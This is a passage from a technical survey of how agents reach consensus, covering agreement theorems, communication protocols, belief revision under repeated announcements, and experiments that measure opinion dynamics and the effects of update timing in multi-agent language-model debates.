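messages, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ, however many possibilities there are. The probability is the one they would assign before receiving any private information. With ε = δ = 0.1, for example, 1,000 messages are enough. The order of growth stays the same if each message is only a two-bit summary of the sender's estimate.

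The proof uses the expected square of the announced probability, which works like an energy function except that it can only rise. Let m be one announcement and m′ the next. Given only m, the expected value of m′ is m, because both estimate the probability of the same event and m′ takes m into account. The expected value of m′² therefore exceeds that of m² by the expected value of (m′ − m)². If m and m′ differ by more than ε with probability above δ, the increase is more than δε². The expected square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so this happens fewer than 1/(δε²) times.

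### What people agree on depends on who speaks first

People who agree may still know less than they would by sharing their evidence. A LessWrong review, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example in which two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although telling each other their rolls would settle the question. If the dice are slightly loaded so that every face has a different probability, each estimate reveals the speaker's roll. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that failures like the one with fair dice are rare, because under almost every prior the first announcements reveal enough.

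The order in which people speak can determine whether such a failure occurs. *Knowledge, consensus and communication* (Krasucki, 1988) gives an example with six equally likely cases. Suppose these are the possible values of a raffle ticket, arranged in a grid. Ana knows the row, Ben knows the column, and each announces the average value of the cases they still think possible.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
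| Top | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 3 | 4 |

The ticket is in the top left and is worth 0. If Ana speaks first, she says 1/2, which rules out the bottom row. The remaining values average 1/2 in either column, so Ben agrees, his answer reveals nothing about the column, and they stay at 1/2. If Ben speaks first, he says 4/3, which reveals that the ticket is in the left column, because he would have said 5/3 for the right one. Ana now knows that the ticket is worth 0, and Ben agrees once she says so. They also agree on 0 if their first announcements are simultaneous. Ben's announcement is less informative when he hears Ana's first.

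In *Communication, consensus and order*, Houy and Ménager (2008) studied agents who value information and may disagree about the order in which to speak. They proved that if it is common knowledge that some agents disagree about which of two orders is better, both orders lead to the same consensus. In the raffle ticket example, Ana and Ben have no such disagreement because both prefer that Ben go first.

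Taking turns can also leave some people permanently less informed. In a well-known puzzle that Krasucki recounts, three men each wear a blue or a red hat and see only the other two hats. All three hats are blue. Someone publicly announces that at least one hat is blue, then asks each man in turn whether he knows the colour of his own.

1. The first man says no, so the other two hats cannot both be red.
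2. The second man says no. If the third hat were red, he would have known that his own was blue.
3. The third man concludes that his hat is blue and says yes.

When the men answer in turn, the first two never learn their own colours, because the answers establish only that the third man's hat is blue, which they could already see. If all three answer simultaneously, they all say no in the first two rounds. The first round rules out a single blue hat and the second rules out exactly two, so in the third round everyone knows his colour. Beliefs stop changing under both schedules, but everyone learns his colour only when the answers are simultaneous. The agreement theorem doesn't apply, because each man is answering a different question.

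### Private messages in a fixed order

When Ana emails Ben and Ben emails Carl, Carl has to consider everything Ana might have told Ben. No single set of possibilities fits what everyone has heard, so the earlier proof of agreement fails. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki published an analysis of this case in 1990, and Krasucki's dissertation gives the results in detail.

They assume that everyone knows the protocol, which specifies who writes to whom at each step. The protocol must also be fair in a stronger sense than a fair schedule is. The links that people use infinitely often must form a strongly connected network. Otherwise, Carl might know the answer and never tell anybody, and the others would have no reason to agree with him.

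The messages can be prices or decisions instead of probabilities, as long as everyone uses the same rule to turn a set of possibilities into a message. Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach showed that two people reach consensus if the rule satisfies the sure-thing condition, which requires that if two separate sets of possibilities lead to the same message, their union does too. Krasucki showed that if a rule violates this condition, some distribution of information leaves two people disagreeing forever.

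Three people can disagree forever even if the condition holds. Krasucki's counterexample has eight possibilities, which one can think of as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Ana knows the answers to questions 1 and 2, Ben to 1 and 3, and Carl to 2 and 3. All follow the same rule:

- Anyone who lacks only the third answer announces the first.
- Anyone who lacks only the second answer announces the third.
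- Anyone who lacks only the first answer announces the second.

Ana writes to Ben, Ben to Carl, and Carl to Ana. Ana tells Ben the first answer, Ben tells Carl the third, and Carl tells Ana the second. Each of them already knows the answer they receive, so nobody learns anything and they repeat their three different messages forever. If they send their messages in the opposite direction, Ana tells Carl the one answer he lacks. Under Krasucki's rule, someone who knows all three answers sends a message that reveals them all, so everyone soon agrees.

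Aumann illustrated the same problem with a story about three detectives. They all trust adults over teenagers, teenagers over children, and children over adults. Each has interviewed two of three witnesses, who accuse different suspects. Every detective tells the next whom he plans to arrest, but the next has already heard that accusation and trusts his other witness more.

A stronger condition, convexity, guarantees consensus under every fair protocol, for any number of people. It applies to rules that assign a number to each set of possibilities. If two sets don't overlap, the number for their union must lie strictly between their two numbers, or equal them if they are the same. Conditional probability satisfies this condition if every possibility has a positive prior probability.

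The proof compares the lowest probabilities that people would announce. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl send probabilities round a ring and nobody learns anything more. Let p be the lowest probability that Ana would announce in any case. Ben learns nothing from her message, so the cases in which she announces p consist of whole groups of cases that he cannot tell apart. The overall probability in these cases is p, so Ben's announcements there average p, and his lowest announcement is no higher than Ana's. By the same reasoning, Carl's lowest is no higher than Ben's, and Ana's is no higher than Carl's, so all three are equal. Since Ben never goes below p and averages p whenever Ana announces p, he announces p in all of those cases. Likewise, Carl announces p whenever Ben does, and Ana whenever Carl does, so all three announce p in the same cases. One can then set these cases aside and repeat the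 argument with the next lowest probability.

If the number assigned to the union of two sets may also equal the number for one of them, consensus is certain for three people but not for four. Krasucki gives an example in which four people in a ring answer yes, no, yes and no forever, and nobody learns anything from the answers they hear.

Some yes-or-no rules still guarantee consensus, such as saying yes when the probability of an event exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two dice with equal probability and rolls it. One is an ordinary die worth $1. The other is worth $100 and shows 1 to 5 with equal probability but never 6. The result is 2. Ana learns that the result is below 4 and values the die at about $55, while Ben learns that it is even and values it at about $45. At a price of $50, only Ana would buy. If they tell each other only whether they would buy,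 Ben infers from Ana's yes that the result is below 4 and therefore 2. He then also values the die at about $55 and would buy it. They also end up agreeing to buy if Ben speaks first.

Krasucki (1996), in *Protocols forcing consensus*, later identified networks on which the sure-thing condition is enough, for example connected networks in which people write to each other in both directions along every link. Once nobody is learning anything more, consider the cases in which Ana announces p and Ben announces q. Since neither learns from the other, these cases consist of whole groups of Ana's and also of whole groups of Ben's. By the sure-thing condition, the message for the whole set must be both p and q, so p and q are the same. The people in the ring of three could disagree only because none of them could reply to the person who wrote to them.

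To guarantee consensus, everyone must also know the protocol. Tsakas and Voorneveld (2011), in *On consensus through communication without a commonly known protocol*, showed that a little private information about who talks to whom can prevent consensus forever, even if the protocol and the messages meet the usual strict conditions. When people communicate privately rather than in public, they may also agree without their agreement becoming common knowledge. *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication* proves that if messages are private and may not arrive, nothing new can become common knowledge, although people may still reach a consensus. Even when messages are reliable, a fair protocol may not make them common knowledge. According to *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus*, they do become common knowledge if people also pass on the latest message they know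 of from everyone else.

### Announcements that people believe but cannot be sure of

All these results assume that people trust announcements completely and discard every possibility that contradicts them. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets studied what happens when people believe an announcement but keep open the chance that it is false. As in BeliefFlow, an agent ranks the possible worlds by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. Smets, in *Learning by Questions and Answers*, compares three ways to respond to an announcement:

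- An update deletes all worlds in which the announcement is false.
- A lexicographic upgrade moves all worlds in which it is true above all the others, without changing the order within either group.
- A conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible worlds in which it is true to the top and leaves the rest in order.

Suppose a restaurant is open and cheap. Ana considers three possible worlds, which from most to least plausible to her are open and expensive (O), closed and cheap (C), and open and cheap (B). A friend truthfully tells her "it's open" and "it's cheap", alternating between the two. The table lists the worlds from most to least plausible.

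| Ana hears | Update | Lexicographic upgrade | Conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | O, C, B | O, C, B | O, C, B |
| "It's open" | O, B | O, B, C | O, C, B |
| "It's cheap" | B | B, C, O | C, O, B |
| "It's open" | B | B, O, C | O, C, B |
| "It's cheap" | B | B, C, O | C, O, B |

With updates, Ana knows the truth after two announcements, and nothing changes afterwards. With lexicographic upgrades, she also believes the truth after two, but the two false worlds keep swapping places below it. With conservative upgrades, she never believes the truth, and her beliefs cycle forever because each new announcement makes her give up what she learned from the one before. If her friend had told her both facts in one message, a conservative upgrade would have put B on top immediately.

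Repeating a true sentence can cause a cycle if the sentence refers to the hearer's own beliefs. In an example from Smets, a pollster believes that Mary will vote Democrat, and thinks it more likely that she won't vote than that she will vote Republican. In fact, she will vote Republican. Someone keeps telling him that either she will vote Republican or he is wrong about whether she will vote Democrat. The first time, the most plausible world where this is true is the one in which she doesn't vote, so a conservative upgrade makes him believe that she won't vote. The sentence is now true in the Democrat world, because there he would be wrong to think that she won't vote Democrat. The second announcement therefore returns him to his original belief, and the cycle restarts. With updates, which delete the worlds where the sentence is false, the first announcement would delete the Democrat world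 and the second would delete the one in which she doesn't vote, leaving only the world in which she votes Republican.

Smets reports which kinds of upgrade make beliefs settle, starting from finitely many worlds:

- Updates always stop changing the ranking, because there are only finitely many worlds to delete.
- True lexicographic upgrades eventually stop changing beliefs, though the rest of the ranking may keep changing.
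- True conservative upgrades may never stop changing beliefs.
- If some of the announcements are false, lexicographic upgrades can also change beliefs forever, for example when "p" and "not-p" alternate.

Lexicographic upgrades make beliefs settle because their effect is similar to deletion. A true announcement holds in the real world, so it moves every world where it is false below the real one and lifts no lower world above it. The set of worlds that rank at least as high as the real one can therefore only shrink. Once it stops shrinking, every later announcement is true in all the worlds left in it, so their order no longer changes, and neither do the agent's beliefs. A conservative upgrade may leave worlds that contradict the announcement above the real one, and a later announcement can promote them again.

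*Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009) studies the same question for joint upgrades, in which a whole group revises its beliefs after each public announcement. It starts from the Muddy Children puzzle, a version of the hat puzzle, but assumes only that the announcements are true and that everyone believes them, not that everyone knows they are always true. The argument for lexicographic upgrades applies to each member's ranking separately, so every member's beliefs about the facts eventually settle. With conservative upgrades, if all members started with Ana's ranking, they would agree with one another after every announcement, but their beliefs would never settle.

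## Measurements on groups of language models

In the models described so far, a researcher chooses the update rule. When the agents are language models, the rule is how each model responds to a prompt containing other agents' messages, so researchers have to measure it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent's answer may change even if its prompt stays the same. If the prompt also includes earlier rounds, the current opinions alone no longer determine what can happen next.

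### How language-model agents take turns

In simultaneous rounds, a program gives every agent the messages from the previous round and waits until all have replied. In round-robin debate, agents speak one after another, and each can read what earlier speakers said in the same round. Agents can also reply when ready, reading whatever messages have arrived by then. Their updates then come at irregular times, and some of their information is out of date.

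Whether updating is synchronous depends on which version of the others' opinions each agent reads, not on the order in which the computer runs the agents. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), the program asks two agents for a message one after the other but shows neither message until both are written, so the messages are simultaneous.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of debate among language-model agents. Most of the studies use similar designs, such as linking every agent to every other and voting at the end, which researchers chose by convention rather than by systematic comparison.

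### Thirty-two agents answering in rounds

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight synchronous rounds. All the agents in a group used the same language model, but each had its own persona. For political statements, the persona was a short profile of a person. For maths problems, it was the worked solution to a different problem. Every question had two possible answers, and El and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents' first answers varied widely.

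Most groups communicated over random networks of mutual links, each marked as friendly or unfriendly. In each round, an agent read the latest messages from neighbours it "tends to agree with" and from those it "tends to disagree with". It answered the question five times, and the majority answer became its opinion. It then sent its neighbours a two-sentence message giving this opinion and one reason for it.

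El and colleagues fitted an update rule to the changes they observed. Let Fᵢ be the number of agent i's friendly neighbours who hold +1 minus the number who hold −1, and let Uᵢ be the same difference for its unfriendly neighbours. The probability that the agent next holds +1 is then

1 / (1 + e^(−hᵢ)), where hᵢ = aFᵢ + bUᵢ + gᵢ,

and gᵢ depends on the persona and the question. This is Glauber's noisy majority rule with two kinds of link, except that all agents apply it at once.

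Across the four models and two kinds of question, a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 and b from −0.47 to 0.73. In six of the eight cases b was positive, so the agents leaned even towards the opinions of neighbours they supposedly tended to disagree with. El and colleagues conclude that unfriendly links were too weak to keep two camps apart, which favoured consensus.

Influence in the fitted rule is symmetric, because links are mutual and all agents in a group share the same a and b. Neighbours with the correct answer had more influence: for GPT-4o-mini, a friendly neighbour had a weight of 3.22 when right and 2.91 when wrong. But this is equivalent to a weight of about 3.07 in both cases plus a constant push of about 0.16 towards the right answer, which acts like a threshold. Without noise, the period-two theorem would therefore apply to these synchronous groups.

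The prompt for a new answer did not include the agent's previous answer, so the self-weight was zero. Such agents can swap opinions forever on a bipartite network, such as the square grid that El and colleagues also used. El and colleagues note that synchronous updating can create oscillations in such a system.

In most settings, the most common type of agent never changed its opinion. The second most common type, "oscillators", changed sides more than twice in eight rounds. That label is weak evidence of a cycle, because an undecided agent that tossed a fair coin each round would get it about 86% of the time. GPT-4o-mini agents changed their answers between consecutive rounds about 38% of the time on maths problems and 26% on political statements, and random switching alone could produce such rates.

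El and colleagues averaged the rule's accuracy over four kinds of case, defined by whether the agent kept or changed its opinion and which answer it ended with. Always predicting "no change" scores 50% on this measure. The fitted rule scored 75–86% when predicting the next round. When it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions, it scored 61–77%, compared with 53–65% for assuming that no agent ever changed its opinion.

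The rule also worked on types of network it was not fitted to, and on a group of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. There it scored 80–82% for the next round and 67–70% for the whole run. No rule could have predicted every group, because repeated runs with the same personas, question and network often ended differently.

Groups usually moved towards consensus, and on maths problems wrong majorities became correct more often than the reverse. But agreement also reflected the models' biases. On political statements, the share of groups leaning right rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma and from 52% to 67% with Qwen.

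### The same agents at random times

El and colleagues also ran an asynchronous version with GPT-4o-mini. They divided each round into 1,000 short intervals and gave every agent a probability of 0.0005 of updating in each interval. Each agent therefore updated about once every two rounds, and no two agents updated at the same time.

This experiment used a version of the rule in which an agent updates during a round with probability ε and otherwise keeps its opinion. At this rate, ε should be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The table shows how often two predictions of the whole run were right on random networks not used for fitting. These are plain percentages, so they are not comparable with the balanced scores above.

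| Questions and schedule | Assuming nobody changes | Fitted rule with ε |
|---|---|---|
| Political, synchronous | 71.6% | 80.3% |
| Political, random times | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Maths, synchronous | 57.7% | 67.8% |
| Maths, random times | 65.0% | 65.9% |

The fitted rule beat the simple assumption by 9 to 10 points under synchronous updating, but by only 1 to 2 points when updates happened at random times. A rule in which everyone updated in every round did worse than predicting no change, scoring 62.8% on political statements and 54.7% on maths. So the experiment only weakly supports the claim that the same model explains both schedules.

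The middle column also measures behaviour, as the share of later answers that matched the agent's first. Agents that updated at random times stayed closer to their starting opinions, but they also updated half as often, so the timing may not be the reason.

The two experiments also differed in that each agent in the asynchronous version, when its turn came, sent a message stating its current answer before choosing a new one. Until its next turn, about two rounds later on average, its neighbours read an answer that it might already have dropped.

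Delays like this can undo the benefit of updating one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns, with Ana first, and each sends their current answer before copying the other's latest message. Ana holds 0, Ben holds 1, and Ben's last message was "1". Ana sends "0" and adopts 1, then Ben sends "1" and adopts 0. Their answers go from (0, 1) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), and back to (0, 1), a cycle of three passes. If they sent their new answers instead, they would agree after one update. If they updated in random order, they would eventually agree despite the delay, since each would at some point update twice in a row.

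### Debating moral dilemmas together or in turn

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared simultaneous and round-robin debate. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, choosing among five verdicts. Their instructions were to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach consensus. A debate stopped as soon as all its participants agreed, or after four rounds.

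In synchronous debates, both models gave their first verdicts independently and then read each other's verdicts and explanations after every round. The last column of the table shows how often each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
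| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong. Even so, the figures clearly show that GPT almost never switched to the other model's answer, and that most agreements after the first round happened because the other model switched to GPT's.

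When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. Two agents that adopt each other's verdicts at the same time only swap them, like the copying pair. Some of the extra changes may have been swaps, although the models could also have moved to a third verdict.

Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model, but failed to reach consensus in 28–31% of them, about twice as often as the 70B version.

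GPT behaved very differently in round-robin debates. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. When GPT spoke first, only about 40% did. The two agreed in 66% of cases without seeing each other's verdicts, so reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to give the same one. Gemini usually agreed with whoever spoke before it. When all three models debated in turn, they reached consensus on almost every dispute.

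Sachdeva and van Nuenen then fitted a statistical model to all these debates. It estimates how much an agent's odds of giving a verdict are multiplied if it gave that verdict in the previous round, and how much they are multiplied for each time another agent has already given it, in an earlier round or the current one.

| Model | Own previous verdict | Others, earlier rounds | Others, same round |
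|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

The first column acts as a self-weight. GPT had the largest, but it was also the most likely to follow others within a round. It seems to have kept verdicts it had already given but readily adopted those it read before giving its own. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar self-weight to GPT but was less likely to choose a verdict that others had already given in the same round.

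The two kinds of debate therefore differ in how many agents judge independently, as well as in timing. In the first round of a synchronous debate, every agent judges alone, but later speakers in a round-robin debate have already read another agent's opinion. In the model of Feldman and colleagues, groups herd for the same reason when most agents hear others before they first speak. High agreement in the round-robin debates may only mean that fewer agents judged independently.

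### Which messages agents can read

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) found much smaller differences. Three small open models forecast how 20 world events would affect inflation. Each debate lasted two rounds and was repeated with five random seeds. In one version, agents read only what others had already said in the current round, while in another they read only the previous round, as in synchronous updating. The models, event descriptions and prompt structure stayed the same.

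Zargari Marandi measured consensus by how much the variance of the forecasts fell from the first round to the second, on a scale from 0 (no fall) to 1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.43 when agents read the current round, 0.36 when they read the previous round and 0.33 when they read nothing from one another. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The last figure shows a weakness in the measure. With no communication, the variance rises and falls by chance, but the measure counts every rise as 0, so the average is well above zero. The measure may also give too low a score to debates in which agents read the current round. Later speakers can move towards earlier ones before the first round ends, which leaves less disagreement to remove in the second. With only 100 debates per version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

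One other version raised consensus significantly, to 0.65. Agents read the previous round, but a judge model also ranked them, made the best-ranked more likely to speak early and silenced the lowest-ranked one. The increase could come from removing an outlying forecast, from the ranking or from the new order, so it is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

### Players who switch at every move

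The clearest alternation among language models comes from repeated games, where the agents choose actions and need not hold any belief. Lorè and colleagues had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of a game. In each round, both chose A or B simultaneously after reading the earlier actions and payoffs. The researchers tested four small open models on four games, describing the situation in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project. For each combination, they ran 100 pairs with messages and 100 without, or 19,200 pairs in total.

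An agent that chose A with a fixed probability p in every round, regardless of the past, would switch between rounds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. Higher rates therefore mean that actions depend on earlier rounds. The table shows how often agents switched, averaged over all games and descriptions.

| Model | Without messages | With a message before each move |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% |
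| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| All four | 63.8% | 18.9% |

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched at all nine opportunities. Switching often lowered their scores. In the game called Harmony, A earns more points whatever the other player does, but both Qwen players switched every round in 591 of 600 games. In 73% of these games they moved together, from both choosing A to both choosing B and back. Each then averaged 2.5 points per round, instead of the 5 they would have earned by always choosing A.

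These players were not copying each other, because, as Lorè and colleagues point out, two players who repeat each other's last action never change once they have chosen the same one. In the remaining 27% of the games, the players alternated out of step, with one choosing A whenever the other chose B. If actions depended only on the previous round, a single fixed rule, switching actions every round, would produce both patterns. Lorè and colleagues mention a tendency to avoid repeating one's latest output as a possible cause, but did not test it.

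A tendency to switch away from one's own last action amounts to a negative self-weight, and taking turns would not stop the alternation it produces. Taking turns would stop the alternation if each player instead did the opposite of the other's last action. Starting from both choosing A, the first player to move would switch to B, and neither would change again. All the games were simultaneous, so a version with turns would help distinguish these explanations.

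When both agents sent each other a non-binding one-sentence message before each move, switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. It rose significantly in five, all of which described a social or team situation. Agents also chose A more often and earned more.

The content of the messages explains only part of the fall in switching. Lorè and colleagues took histories from games with messages and changed only the latest message in the prompt. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by about 13 points compared with no message, and irrelevant text lowered it by 7. Over whole games, the fall was 83 points. Feedback may explain part of the difference, because steadier early rounds give the agents a steadier history to respond to.

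### Assuming one update at a time

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, updated one randomly chosen agent at a time. They argued that synchronous updating can cause artificial oscillations and that people and agents without a shared clock rarely act at the same time.

The first experiment measured how much peer disagreement it took to change an agent's answer. The prompt gave the agent its own previous answer and the percentages of its peers who had given the same or the opposite answer. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the amount depended on the question and on the agent's starting answer. Asked whether it felt positive about green energy because of the financial benefits, an agent that had said "yes" changed its answer half the time when 55% of its peers disagreed, while an agent that had said "no" changed its answer that often only when 95% disagreed.

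Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then put this question to 100 agents on ten networks, starting with 20 agents on one side and 80 on the other. If the minority said "yes", all groups quickly agreed on "no". If the minority said "no", the result depended on the network. Groups always reached consensus on a regular network in which agents were linked only to nearby agents, and never did when every agent was linked to every other.

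The thresholds explain the results in the fully linked groups. An agent in the minority disagrees with about 81% of the others, and one in the majority disagrees with about 20%. A "no" minority therefore keeps its answer, because 81% is below its 95% threshold for switching, while a "yes" minority switches. Ignoring randomness, the result is the same under synchronous updating.

An agent could alternate only if more than 55% of its peers said "no" at one step and at least 95% said "yes" at the next, so most of them would have to switch at once. That is unlikely if a random 20% of the group starts with the opposite answer. The update schedule probably mattered little here, but confirming this would have required a synchronous run.

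An experiment in which agents only update one at a time can show how opinions spread under that schedule, but not that the schedule caused the consensus or that the same agents would have oscillated under another. Oscillations would not be artificial in a debate program that runs in rounds, because its agents update at the same time.

Asynchronous updating may not guarantee that the agents settle. In a replication of the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini often changed its answer when only 40–50% of its peers disagreed. If this holds for both "yes" and "no" answers, the agents give negative weight to their own current answers, so the proof that asynchronous updating must stop does not apply.

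### Separating timing from information

None of these experiments varies timing alone. El and colleagues come closest, but their two versions also differ in the number of updates per agent and in how old the messages are. Sachdeva and van Nuenen change both the order of speaking and what agents know when they first answer. Zargari Marandi changes which messages agents can read. Lorè and colleagues keep all moves simultaneous and add messages. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use only single updates.

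What agents read can strongly affect their answers by itself. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o agents judge gender stereotypes over ten rounds, adding and removing a summary of the other agents' answers. When the summary was in the prompt, an agent's answers stayed closer to its previous position, which already included some of its peers' views. The effect disappeared as soon as Liu removed the summary. The agents seem to have responded to the current prompt without gradually changing their opinions, so even a small difference between prompts could be mistaken for an effect of timing.

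A better test of debates would separate how agents form their first answers from how they revise them, which gives four versions:

| First answers | Everyone revises together | Agents revise in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Given in private | Synchronous debate | Missing |
| Given in turn, after reading earlier speakers | Missing | Round-robin debate |

Comparing the two columns would show the effect of timing, and comparing the two rows would show the effect of hearing others first. Both versions in a row should start from the same saved answers. All agents should update equally often, using the same form of prompt with each neighbour's latest answer. Each update should start a new conversation, because a growing transcript would give agents different histories under different schedules.

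The debates should continue after everyone agrees, to show whether the agreement lasts. Researchers would also need to repeat the same prompt many times to estimate how often an agent changes its answer by chance. A profile of answers then counts as settled if agents leave it no more often than that.

If agents follow something like majority rule, synchronous updating should cause alternation mainly on two-sided networks, and adding links within each side should make it rarer. Agents that avoid repeating themselves should instead alternate on any network and under any schedule. The test should also vary whether each agent's prompt includes its own last answer, because this may change how much weight the agent gives its own opinion. It would need to include current models as well, since results from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 may not hold for them.
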